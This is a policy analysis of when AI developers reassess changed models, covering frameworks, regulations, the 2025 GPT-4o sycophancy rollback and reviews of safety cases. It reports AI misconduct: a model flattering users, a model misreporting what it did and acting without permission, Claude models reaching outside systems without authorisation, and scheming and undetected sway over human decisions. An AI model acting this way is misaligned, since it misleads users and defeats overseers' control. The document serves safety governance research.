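Human oversight also depends on experience with a particular version. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, note that users learn over time when to trust a system and how to interpret its warnings. After a silent update, their habits may fit the old version better than the new one. For example, a clinician who knows that an AI scribe rarely gets doses wrong will check them quickly, and may keep doing so after an update makes dose errors more common. If the safety case relies on the clinician's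 checks as a control, that control is now weaker. Ferrario and Hatherley argue against announcing every change, because users would be overwhelmed by notices that don't matter to them.

Internal use deserves separate analysis because the developer's staff may give a model more access than customers would and may reduce its safeguards, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Conversely, evidence that a model is safe when used by a few hundred trained researchers doesn't show that it is safe when used by the public.

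### What the developer loses by publishing the weights

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can rerun its refusal tests on each customer's fine-tuned version and decline to serve any that fail. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model, remove the surrounding safeguards or connect new tools, and the developer may never find out.

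Cao and colleagues made all their versions from openly available models, without needing the original developers' permission. They trained on ordinary data and weren't trying to weaken the models' refusals, yet most of their versions had weaker ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore can't rely on the original model's refusals in its safety case. It has to show that the risk would be acceptable even in modified versions, most likely because the model would lack the dangerous capability with any tools and training that people could plausibly add. This is much harder to show, and the developer must do it before release because it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

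Publishing weights also helps safety research. Cao and colleagues could examine the models' internal states, and Schreiber and Goldstein could examine saved copies from different stages of training. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to such copies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI keeps on its own servers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT shows how a developer can run many tests and still miss an important change. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The model became noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

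The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score highly on reward signals more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

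Before the release, OpenAI checked the new version in several ways:

- Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Experts talked to the model at length to judge how it behaved, in what the company calls "vibe checks".
- Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
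- A small number of users tried the new version in a comparison with the old one, known as an A/B test.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

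OpenAI weighed these impressions against good results from automated tests and signs that users liked the new version. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to check the result. A model that had learned to please people would do well on the test whether or not its answers were good for them. The expert testers were a more independent check because they weren't seeking praise from the model.

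The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched the early signs over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published the longer account on May 2.

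OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when its only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' judgement. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised better update notices that explain known limitations.

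### Would a hazard log have caught it?

A maintained hazard log might well have exposed the missing test. Sycophancy was a known hazard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had a whole section against it. A hazard log entry would also have had to name the causes, the controls and the evidence that the controls worked.

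The entry could have listed "training rewards agreeable answers" as a cause and the main reward signal as a control. When the team added thumbs-up data, a reviewer of the log would have had reason to ask whether the new signal strengthened the cause or weakened the control, and would have found that no release test measured the effect. The testers' vague unease would then have counted as evidence about a known hazard, and someone would have had to justify proceeding.

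There are good reasons to doubt this would have stopped the release. OpenAI says personal advice wasn't a primary focus at the time, so its staff might have rated the harm as minor. They might also have accepted the A/B test as evidence that the control worked. A reviewer who examined the changes one at a time could have approved each, since the fault seems to have come from their combination. OpenAI already had a document that warned against sycophancy but hadn't turned that warning into a test. Adding the same warning to a log would have achieved little unless a named person had to check the entry against each new version and had the authority to challenge the launch.

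The log would have been more likely to help after the rollback, because the next team to add a reward signal could have read in it what happened last time, which test OpenAI had introduced, and what result would be unacceptable.

### Updates that preserve or improve safety

Many updates leave safety intact. In 54 of the 138 versions that Cao and colleagues made, compliance with harmful requests rose by less than 10 points or fell. All six versions of Qwen3-32B trained on maths or medical data complied slightly less often than the original, by only a few requests out of 288. *RefusalGuard* describes a training method that preserves refusals much better than standard fine-tuning and still gives competitive results in maths. OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt was also an update, and a slow reassessment beforehand would have left the sycophantic version running for longer.

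A newer model can also be safer than its predecessor. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of tests, compared with 48% for its predecessor without safeguards. The comparison doesn't show how the predecessor would have done with its safeguards in place.

The improvement didn't carry over to the next version. Later the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at completing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when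 that might be unsafe. Those faults would have been especially serious in an agent with access to a user's email and money.

OpenAI's decision was consistent with its 2025 promise to let behaviour problems block a release. OpenAI also had stronger evidence than in 2025, when the measurements looked good and only testers' impressions suggested trouble. GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on tests designed to find such problems.

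Some researchers hope to guarantee that an update preserves a safety property, so that developers don't have to repeat all the tests. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start with a model that already meets a stated requirement, such as a maximum error rate on a task. They calculate a region around its current weights in which every version of the model also meets the requirement. The guarantee holds whatever data developers then train the model on, because the method moves the new weights back into the region if they fall outside it. The calculation uses a finite sample of inputs, so the guarantee about new inputs of the same kind holds only with a stated probability.

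Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying hate speech, which are far simpler than controlling a frontier model's behaviour. A larger version would still protect only properties that somebody had measured. OpenAI couldn't have used it to prevent the April 2025 failure without first building the sycophancy test its release process lacked.

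## When must AI developers reassess a changed model?

In most cases, an AI developer must reassess a changed model only if the developer itself decides that the change is significant. The main rules for frontier AI tend to require a formal analysis only if the developer judges that a model has become much more capable or more dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice is the main exception, because it also lists new tools, new uses and incidents as reasons to reassess a model. By contrast, DCB0129 requires makers of health software to analyse every modification, and to write a new report if the risk has changed.

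### Anthropic's timetable

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models and practices as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Because the reports aren't tied to model releases, a modest upgrade launched the day after a coverage date could go almost seven months before a Risk Report covers it.

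Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than every model it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

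Anthropic is right to compare each model with every model already analysed. If it compared each one only with its immediate predecessor, ten small upgrades could add up to a large one without any of them counting as significant. But the policy doesn't put a number on "significantly", so the company decides when a change is large enough to qualify.

The trigger for public models also depends on capability alone. Suppose Anthropic retrained a public model on users' approval and made it sycophantic, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The new version would be no more capable than the old one, so the first trigger wouldn't apply. The second trigger, which depends on risk, might apply, but only if the company also used the model internally and judged the added risk to be large.

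The policy is even looser about safeguards. Anthropic promises either to follow the practices described in its Risk Report or to track noteworthy changes and report them, usually in the next Risk Report. It can therefore loosen a filter now and explain the change months later. It says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk, but the policy doesn't require a new assessment before the change.

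Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic publishes the report with redactions and must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the full text.

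Version 3.4 of the policy contains no compute trigger, whereas earlier versions contained numbers that an outsider could at least have asked about. From October 2024, Anthropic had to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months (previously three) of accumulated improvements made after the main training. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed its last evaluations under the old rule three days late and argues that the longer interval would prevent rushed testing.

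The consequences of a bad assessment have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has instead recommended protections for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

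### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. It gives four examples. The first is a new frontier model meant for external release. The second is a new agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. The third is an incremental update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. The fourth is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding major features, if the change means the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

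Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of that fourth example. OpenAI's framework applied when the company gave GPT-6 Astra an email account and a browser in the form of Dots, whether or not the model's weights had changed. The framework at least calls for OpenAI to consider whether its existing reports still describe the product, although OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, called for testing whenever effective compute more than doubled, but the 2025 version dropped that threshold.

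The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need a new assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. If a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without extra protection, the company's governance bodies review a safety case before an external launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, this review also covers large-scale internal deployment. Google publishes its results in model cards and separate framework reports. Under the original 2024 framework, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

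Google DeepMind relies on a safety margin between tests. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company assumes in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that if a model stays below an alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. This assumption is reasonable as long as capabilities grow more slowly than the margin allows, but the reviewers point out that the company is also trying to improve some of the abilities its safety case says its models lack.

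### What the EU expects when something changes

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks to society at large are acceptable. It must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include:

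- further training, additional tools or more computing per answer, if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do;
- material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new findings that cast doubt on the original tests or the risk assessment.

These examples cover changes to the system, its surroundings and what people know about it. The reference to similar models is especially useful because an incident like the attack on Hugging Face can then oblige developers other than OpenAI to act as well.

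The deadline depends on what prompted the reassessment. If a developer deliberately changes its model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before it offers the changed version in the EU. If an incident or a new discovery prompted the reassessment, it must update the report within a reasonable time. A signatory must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable replacement will arrive within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

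The last exception can save a developer a lot of work, including some of the independent testing the Code otherwise expects. To use it, the developer must have properly assessed the risks of an earlier reference model and know well how that model works. The new model must not create a materially different route to harm or have any known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

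This makes sense for a small update, because repeating every test would add little. The weak point is the word "known". Betley and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o on insecure code, and a benchmark of dangerous capabilities would probably have shown little change in them. A developer that hadn't yet heard of emergent misalignment could therefore have sincerely declared such a model as safe as the original.

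No EU official approves a model before release. The AI Office receives the reports, but the public may see only a summary. The Act lets the Commission enforce the rules from August 2, 2026. The Code mainly covers models on the EU market, although it asks signatories to run lighter evaluations at set points during development.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

A business that fine-tunes somebody else's model may take on legal duties of its own. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the business becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, a change counts as significant if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the business can't find out how much computing the original took, and the original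 belongs to the most powerful class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

Very few customers will come near that. The original Llama 3.1 8B learned from about 15 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. If each of the 1,600 examples in the light fine-tuning by Cao and colleagues had been 1,000 tokens long, one pass through them would have used about a ten-millionth of the original computing. Yet that training was enough to undo many of the model's refusals. (Llama 3.1 8B is too small for the EU's strictest duties, but the arithmetic would be similar for a larger model.)

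The Commission has a practical reason to set a high threshold, since a low one would make thousands of small firms model providers. But the threshold is based on computing power, and a change that uses little computing power can still remove a safeguard. If a customer's fine-tuning falls below the threshold, nobody may have a duty to assess the modified version under the rules for general-purpose models. The original developer can assess that version only if it hosts it.

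The AI Act has a different test, with no minimum amount of computing, for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change to one of these systems counts as a substantial modification, and requires a new conformity assessment, if it wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and either alters the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the Act.

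### California and New York

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk in the report.

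SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The law itself doesn't define a substantial modification, so the definition can change as the technology does, but two companies can also legally treat the same update differently.

The law requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, and to send the state a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

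Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, but this requirement may not make all their voluntary promises binding. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the separate compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could probably miss the 30-day deadline for an internal model without violating its SB 53 framework, although the law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

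New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law follows California's closely, including on substantially modified models, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Congress could still override both states' laws. Calvin also criticised a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic in 2026, that would have displaced significant parts of state law.

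### Which changes trigger a reassessment?

The columns for OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to their 2025 frameworks. New York's entries from January 2027 should largely match California's.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Reassess if capability rises unexpectedly | Reassess if capability rises materially | Update if the old justification no longer holds | New report if the developer considers the change substantial |
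| New tool | No rule before the next Risk Report | Reassess if the old reports no longer apply | Unclear, as the rule refers to new versions of a model | Named as a trigger | Unclear, as the developer defines "substantial" |
| Changed safeguard | No rule beforehand; noteworthy changes go in the next Risk Report | Reassess if the old reports no longer apply | No fixed trigger; the company may update a safety case | Update if the old justification no longer holds | No specific rule |
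| New context | No rule, unless a much more capable model goes public | Named as a trigger | Assess before the first external release | Named as a trigger | No specific rule after the first release |
| New incident | No rule before the next Risk Report | Not among the examples | No fixed trigger; the company may update a safety case | Named as a trigger | Tell the state; no duty to reassess |

The incident row has the biggest gaps. California's rule requires a report to the authorities, which is different from working out which claims in the safety case the incident has undermined. English hospitals and their suppliers must work this out under requirement 7.2.2, but among the AI rules, only the EU's clearly requires it.

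A company can do more than its own policy requires, as Anthropic has done after incidents. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

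The fourth case occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by that model in February, without knowing about the incident. A rule requiring reassessment after an incident would have made no difference for seven months, because nobody had noticed the incident.

### How often do developers revise their reports?

Anthropic's reports have changed after publication more than once. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one from February 11 and one it received on March 3, and expected the public text to change to match the second. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, and again expected the public version to change. Two copies of Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview have different page numbers,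 which suggests another revision, possibly a trivial one.

These revisions were worthwhile improvements to the account of a model that had already been assessed, but they were not reassessments prompted by a change to the model. OpenAI published one such reassessment in May 2025, when it moved its browser agent, Operator, from GPT-4o to the newer model o3. It appeared as an addendum to o3's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards.

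A third kind of revision corrects an old conclusion. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the company's second Risk Report from a security specialist's point of view, notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened an earlier rating concerning help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It did so after discovering a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block such help. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

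Triggers based on capability can't catch this kind of failure. The filter was only partly working, so the safety argument was weaker than it looked, but no new model had appeared and nobody had decided to change anything. Frequent tests of the safeguards themselves would have been more likely to catch the error. The periodic report did at least bring it into the open, which is a reason to keep a timetable alongside the other triggers.

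These cases show that developers revise their reports, but not how often. To calculate a rate, a researcher would have to archive every version of each report and system card and compare their dates with the developer's release dates.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

METR's reviews of these reports are the most revealing evidence of how well the reports would hold up after a model upgrade. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models with good aims.

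They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters which premise a safety case relies on most. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if the model is capable of causing it, the model has aims that would lead it to do so, and the safeguards fail. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions to its left hold.

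| Situation | Capable | Harmful aims | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case resting on weak capability | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| The same case after an upgrade | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Case resting on aims and safeguards | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% |
| The same case after an upgrade | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |

Both cases start with the same overall risk, so a reader who saw only the word "low" couldn't tell them apart. A more capable model multiplies the risk by fifty in the first case and by two in the second. The real difference may be smaller, because a more capable model could also be better at hiding its aims or evading monitors, which would weaken the second case too. But limited capability is the only premise that developers are deliberately trying to make false. Each successful upgrade reduces the safety margin, even if nothing goes wrong with the model's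 training or the company's safeguards.

Under Anthropic's policy, an early argument about misalignment "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations", but should later draw on monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about the models' behaviour. The first claim in Anthropic's August report is that the models lack strong covert capabilities, and one of the limitations it lists is that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". METR's review suggests that Anthropic still relied mostly on the capability argument at a time when the other arguments weren't ready to replace it.

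A capability argument automatically extends to weaker models. Anthropic's February report made its claim about automated research for "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model", so the company could release a weaker model without making a new argument. The claim did not cover stronger models. Anthropic had tried a broader approach in 2025, arguing that its findings about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

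### Can testers still measure the limits?

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited depends on tests that can establish those limits, and the tests are becoming too easy to do so. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model couldn't do. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper limit on the model's capabilities with these tasks and would need to develop harder ones.

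METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended task, on the trend across earlier models, and on a little extra information from Anthropic. These are reasonable grounds, but a judgement based on trends is more vulnerable to a sudden jump in capability than one based on a test the model clearly fails.

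The same difficulty affects Anthropic's claims about AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The August report rated the risk "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

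A developer and a well-informed reviewer can therefore agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether it should have triggered an early warning. This is a problem for any system of triggers, because an early warning is supposed to start the extra work before the risk is high.

Anthropic has also found its threshold for automated research hard to define. The threshold is crossed if AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the rate of progress. To meet the second condition, capabilities that had previously grown ninefold in a year by some measure would have to grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the second condition wouldn't be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress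 would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

That choice is defensible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But it also affects outside scrutiny, because the policy requires an external review only if a report covers models that have crossed this threshold and has redactions that would prevent a reader from properly judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, and Anthropic can volunteer for one, as it has done repeatedly.

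### How Anthropic has responded

Anthropic has responded to these reviews most clearly by giving reviewers more access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. Anthropic has since announced new terms for independent evaluators, and for the November reviews it gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data.

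The public can check less of this than METR can. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

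Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, because details of how AI speeds up its research could help a competitor do the same. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about how to combine it. Outside readers can't interpret this evidence themselves, so when the next model arrives they will have little basis for judging which parts of the old assessment still apply.

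## How can a safety argument state when it stops holding?

A safety case can state when it stops holding if it records which system, setting and tests each claim depends on, and which changes would require someone to recheck that claim. Google DeepMind did this only loosely in its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the outside experts who reviewed it have proposed how to do it better.

### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

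Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming inside the company, even if it had such aims. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which means understanding what it is and the setting it is running in.
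- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

If both premises are true, the company doesn't have to show that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder. The first premise rests on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

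*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They first read the safety case separately to avoid groupthink. They then mapped the ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-arguments. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

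The reviewers found the case unusually explicit for a public document about a frontier model, and commended the company for releasing its tests. But they couldn't tell whether the case covered the language model alone or the model together with its scaffold, memory, tools and safeguards. They drew a diagram of a realistic deployment with eleven components, and found that the company had tested only one of them, the language model.

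The missing boundary makes it hard to know when the case expires, because other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. A model with long-term memory can gradually collect details about its surroundings that it didn't have in the tests. A scaffold can chain actions that each look harmless. Adding either one might make the second premise false, even if the model's weights don't change.

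It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind's own teams or by the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. If the company extended the model from DeepMind to the rest of Google, outsiders could not tell whether the safety case already covered the wider use.

The company expected its conclusion to hold for "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers call this time limit informal because the company didn't tie it to anything measurable or explain what would invalidate the case sooner. Stealth depends on planning and on modelling what other people know, and the company would probably improve both abilities during those four months to make its products more useful.

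The reviewers also attacked the first premise. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Causing that damage required access to a trusted channel and a failure of the ordinary checks, but no stealth. Because this was an accident, it doesn't show that a schemer could easily do the same, but it undermines the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's own tests also found that models could sway human decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. If the first premise was wrong from the start, adding an expiry date would not have fixed the safety argument.

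The reviewers couldn't determine whether the safety case informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card cites the case, but the company's later safety framework describes this approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the company meant it as research. But if it was only research, the public doesn't know what argument the company relied on instead.

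### Validity conditions and triggers

The reviewers recommend that a developer set measurable limits on the model version, the deployment context and the model's capabilities, and state how long the safety case should last. The developer should also name the events that require a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. Staff would add near misses and odd behaviour to the hazard log.

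For the Gemini case, the conditions might have looked like this. All the limits are invented.

| Subject | The case holds only if | Reassess when |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights are the ones tested | Anyone plans further training |
| System | The model has no memory between tasks and no internet access | A team asks for a new tool or longer memory |
| Context | Only 300 named researchers use it, and a person reviews all its code | Another department requests access, or reviewers fall behind |
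| Capability | It succeeds in under 20% of attempts at the stealth tests | It succeeds in 10% |
| Time | Less than four months have passed | Three months have passed |

A validity condition marks the point at which the argument fails, so the trigger for reassessment should come earlier. If the developer starts work on a new safety case only when the model reaches 20% on the stealth tests, it will be running the model without a valid safety case until the new one is ready. The right gap between the trigger and the validity condition depends on how fast the score is rising and how long a reassessment takes. One external review of this kind took three months.

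*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes live certification, a similar arrangement for outside auditors. Each certificate would name the model version, the safety configuration and how the developer offers the model. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns auditors against overreacting to small changes and acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on which changes are material.

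There is no agreement about timing either. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update a safety case among the questions that needed research. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) couldn't agree on how often to update models of AI risk. They generally preferred to update when the evidence changed substantially, because a fixed schedule alone leads to updates that are too slow in some periods and unnecessary in others. That is sensible as long as developers keep a fixed schedule as a backstop, because an event can't prompt an update until someone notices it. Anthropic's faulty filter went unnoticed for eleven months.

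### Tracing claims to their evidence

Once a trigger fires, someone has to work out which parts of the argument the change affects. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) reports that engineers have traditionally done this by hand, and proposes software to highlight some of the effects. *ACCESS* (2024) cites research showing that most of the work was still manual, and that some engineers had no record of which evidence depended on which part of the system.

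*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes a later method that starts with a model of the original system, its safety case and a map of the links between them. Given a list of changes, an algorithm follows the links and marks each element of the safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a persistent alert from a running system can also reopen a claim, which then needs new evidence and a new version number.

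Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, adapts the idea to AI systems. For every piece of evidence, the developer records the exact configuration it came from, including the model, prompt, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. The record also has a date for review, an optional expiry date and a rating of how heavily the evidence depends on each component. When a component changes, the developer looks up the effect:

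| Size of the change | If the component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still applies. "Retest" means the developer must repeat the test before using the evidence for new decisions, though the system can keep running until a stated deadline. If the evidence is invalid, any claim resting on it becomes unresolved, and whoever authorised the system has to reconsider that decision.

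Srivastava gives the invented example of a customer service agent that can issue refunds up to a limit. A separate server blocks anything larger, whatever the model requests. If the company replaces the model with a major new version, the evidence that oversized refunds fail becomes invalid, because it depends critically on the model. The evidence from a drill that checks the monitoring needs only a review. The evidence from a test of how quickly staff notice a problem remains valid, because it doesn't depend on the model. The company therefore has to redo only the work on oversized refunds.

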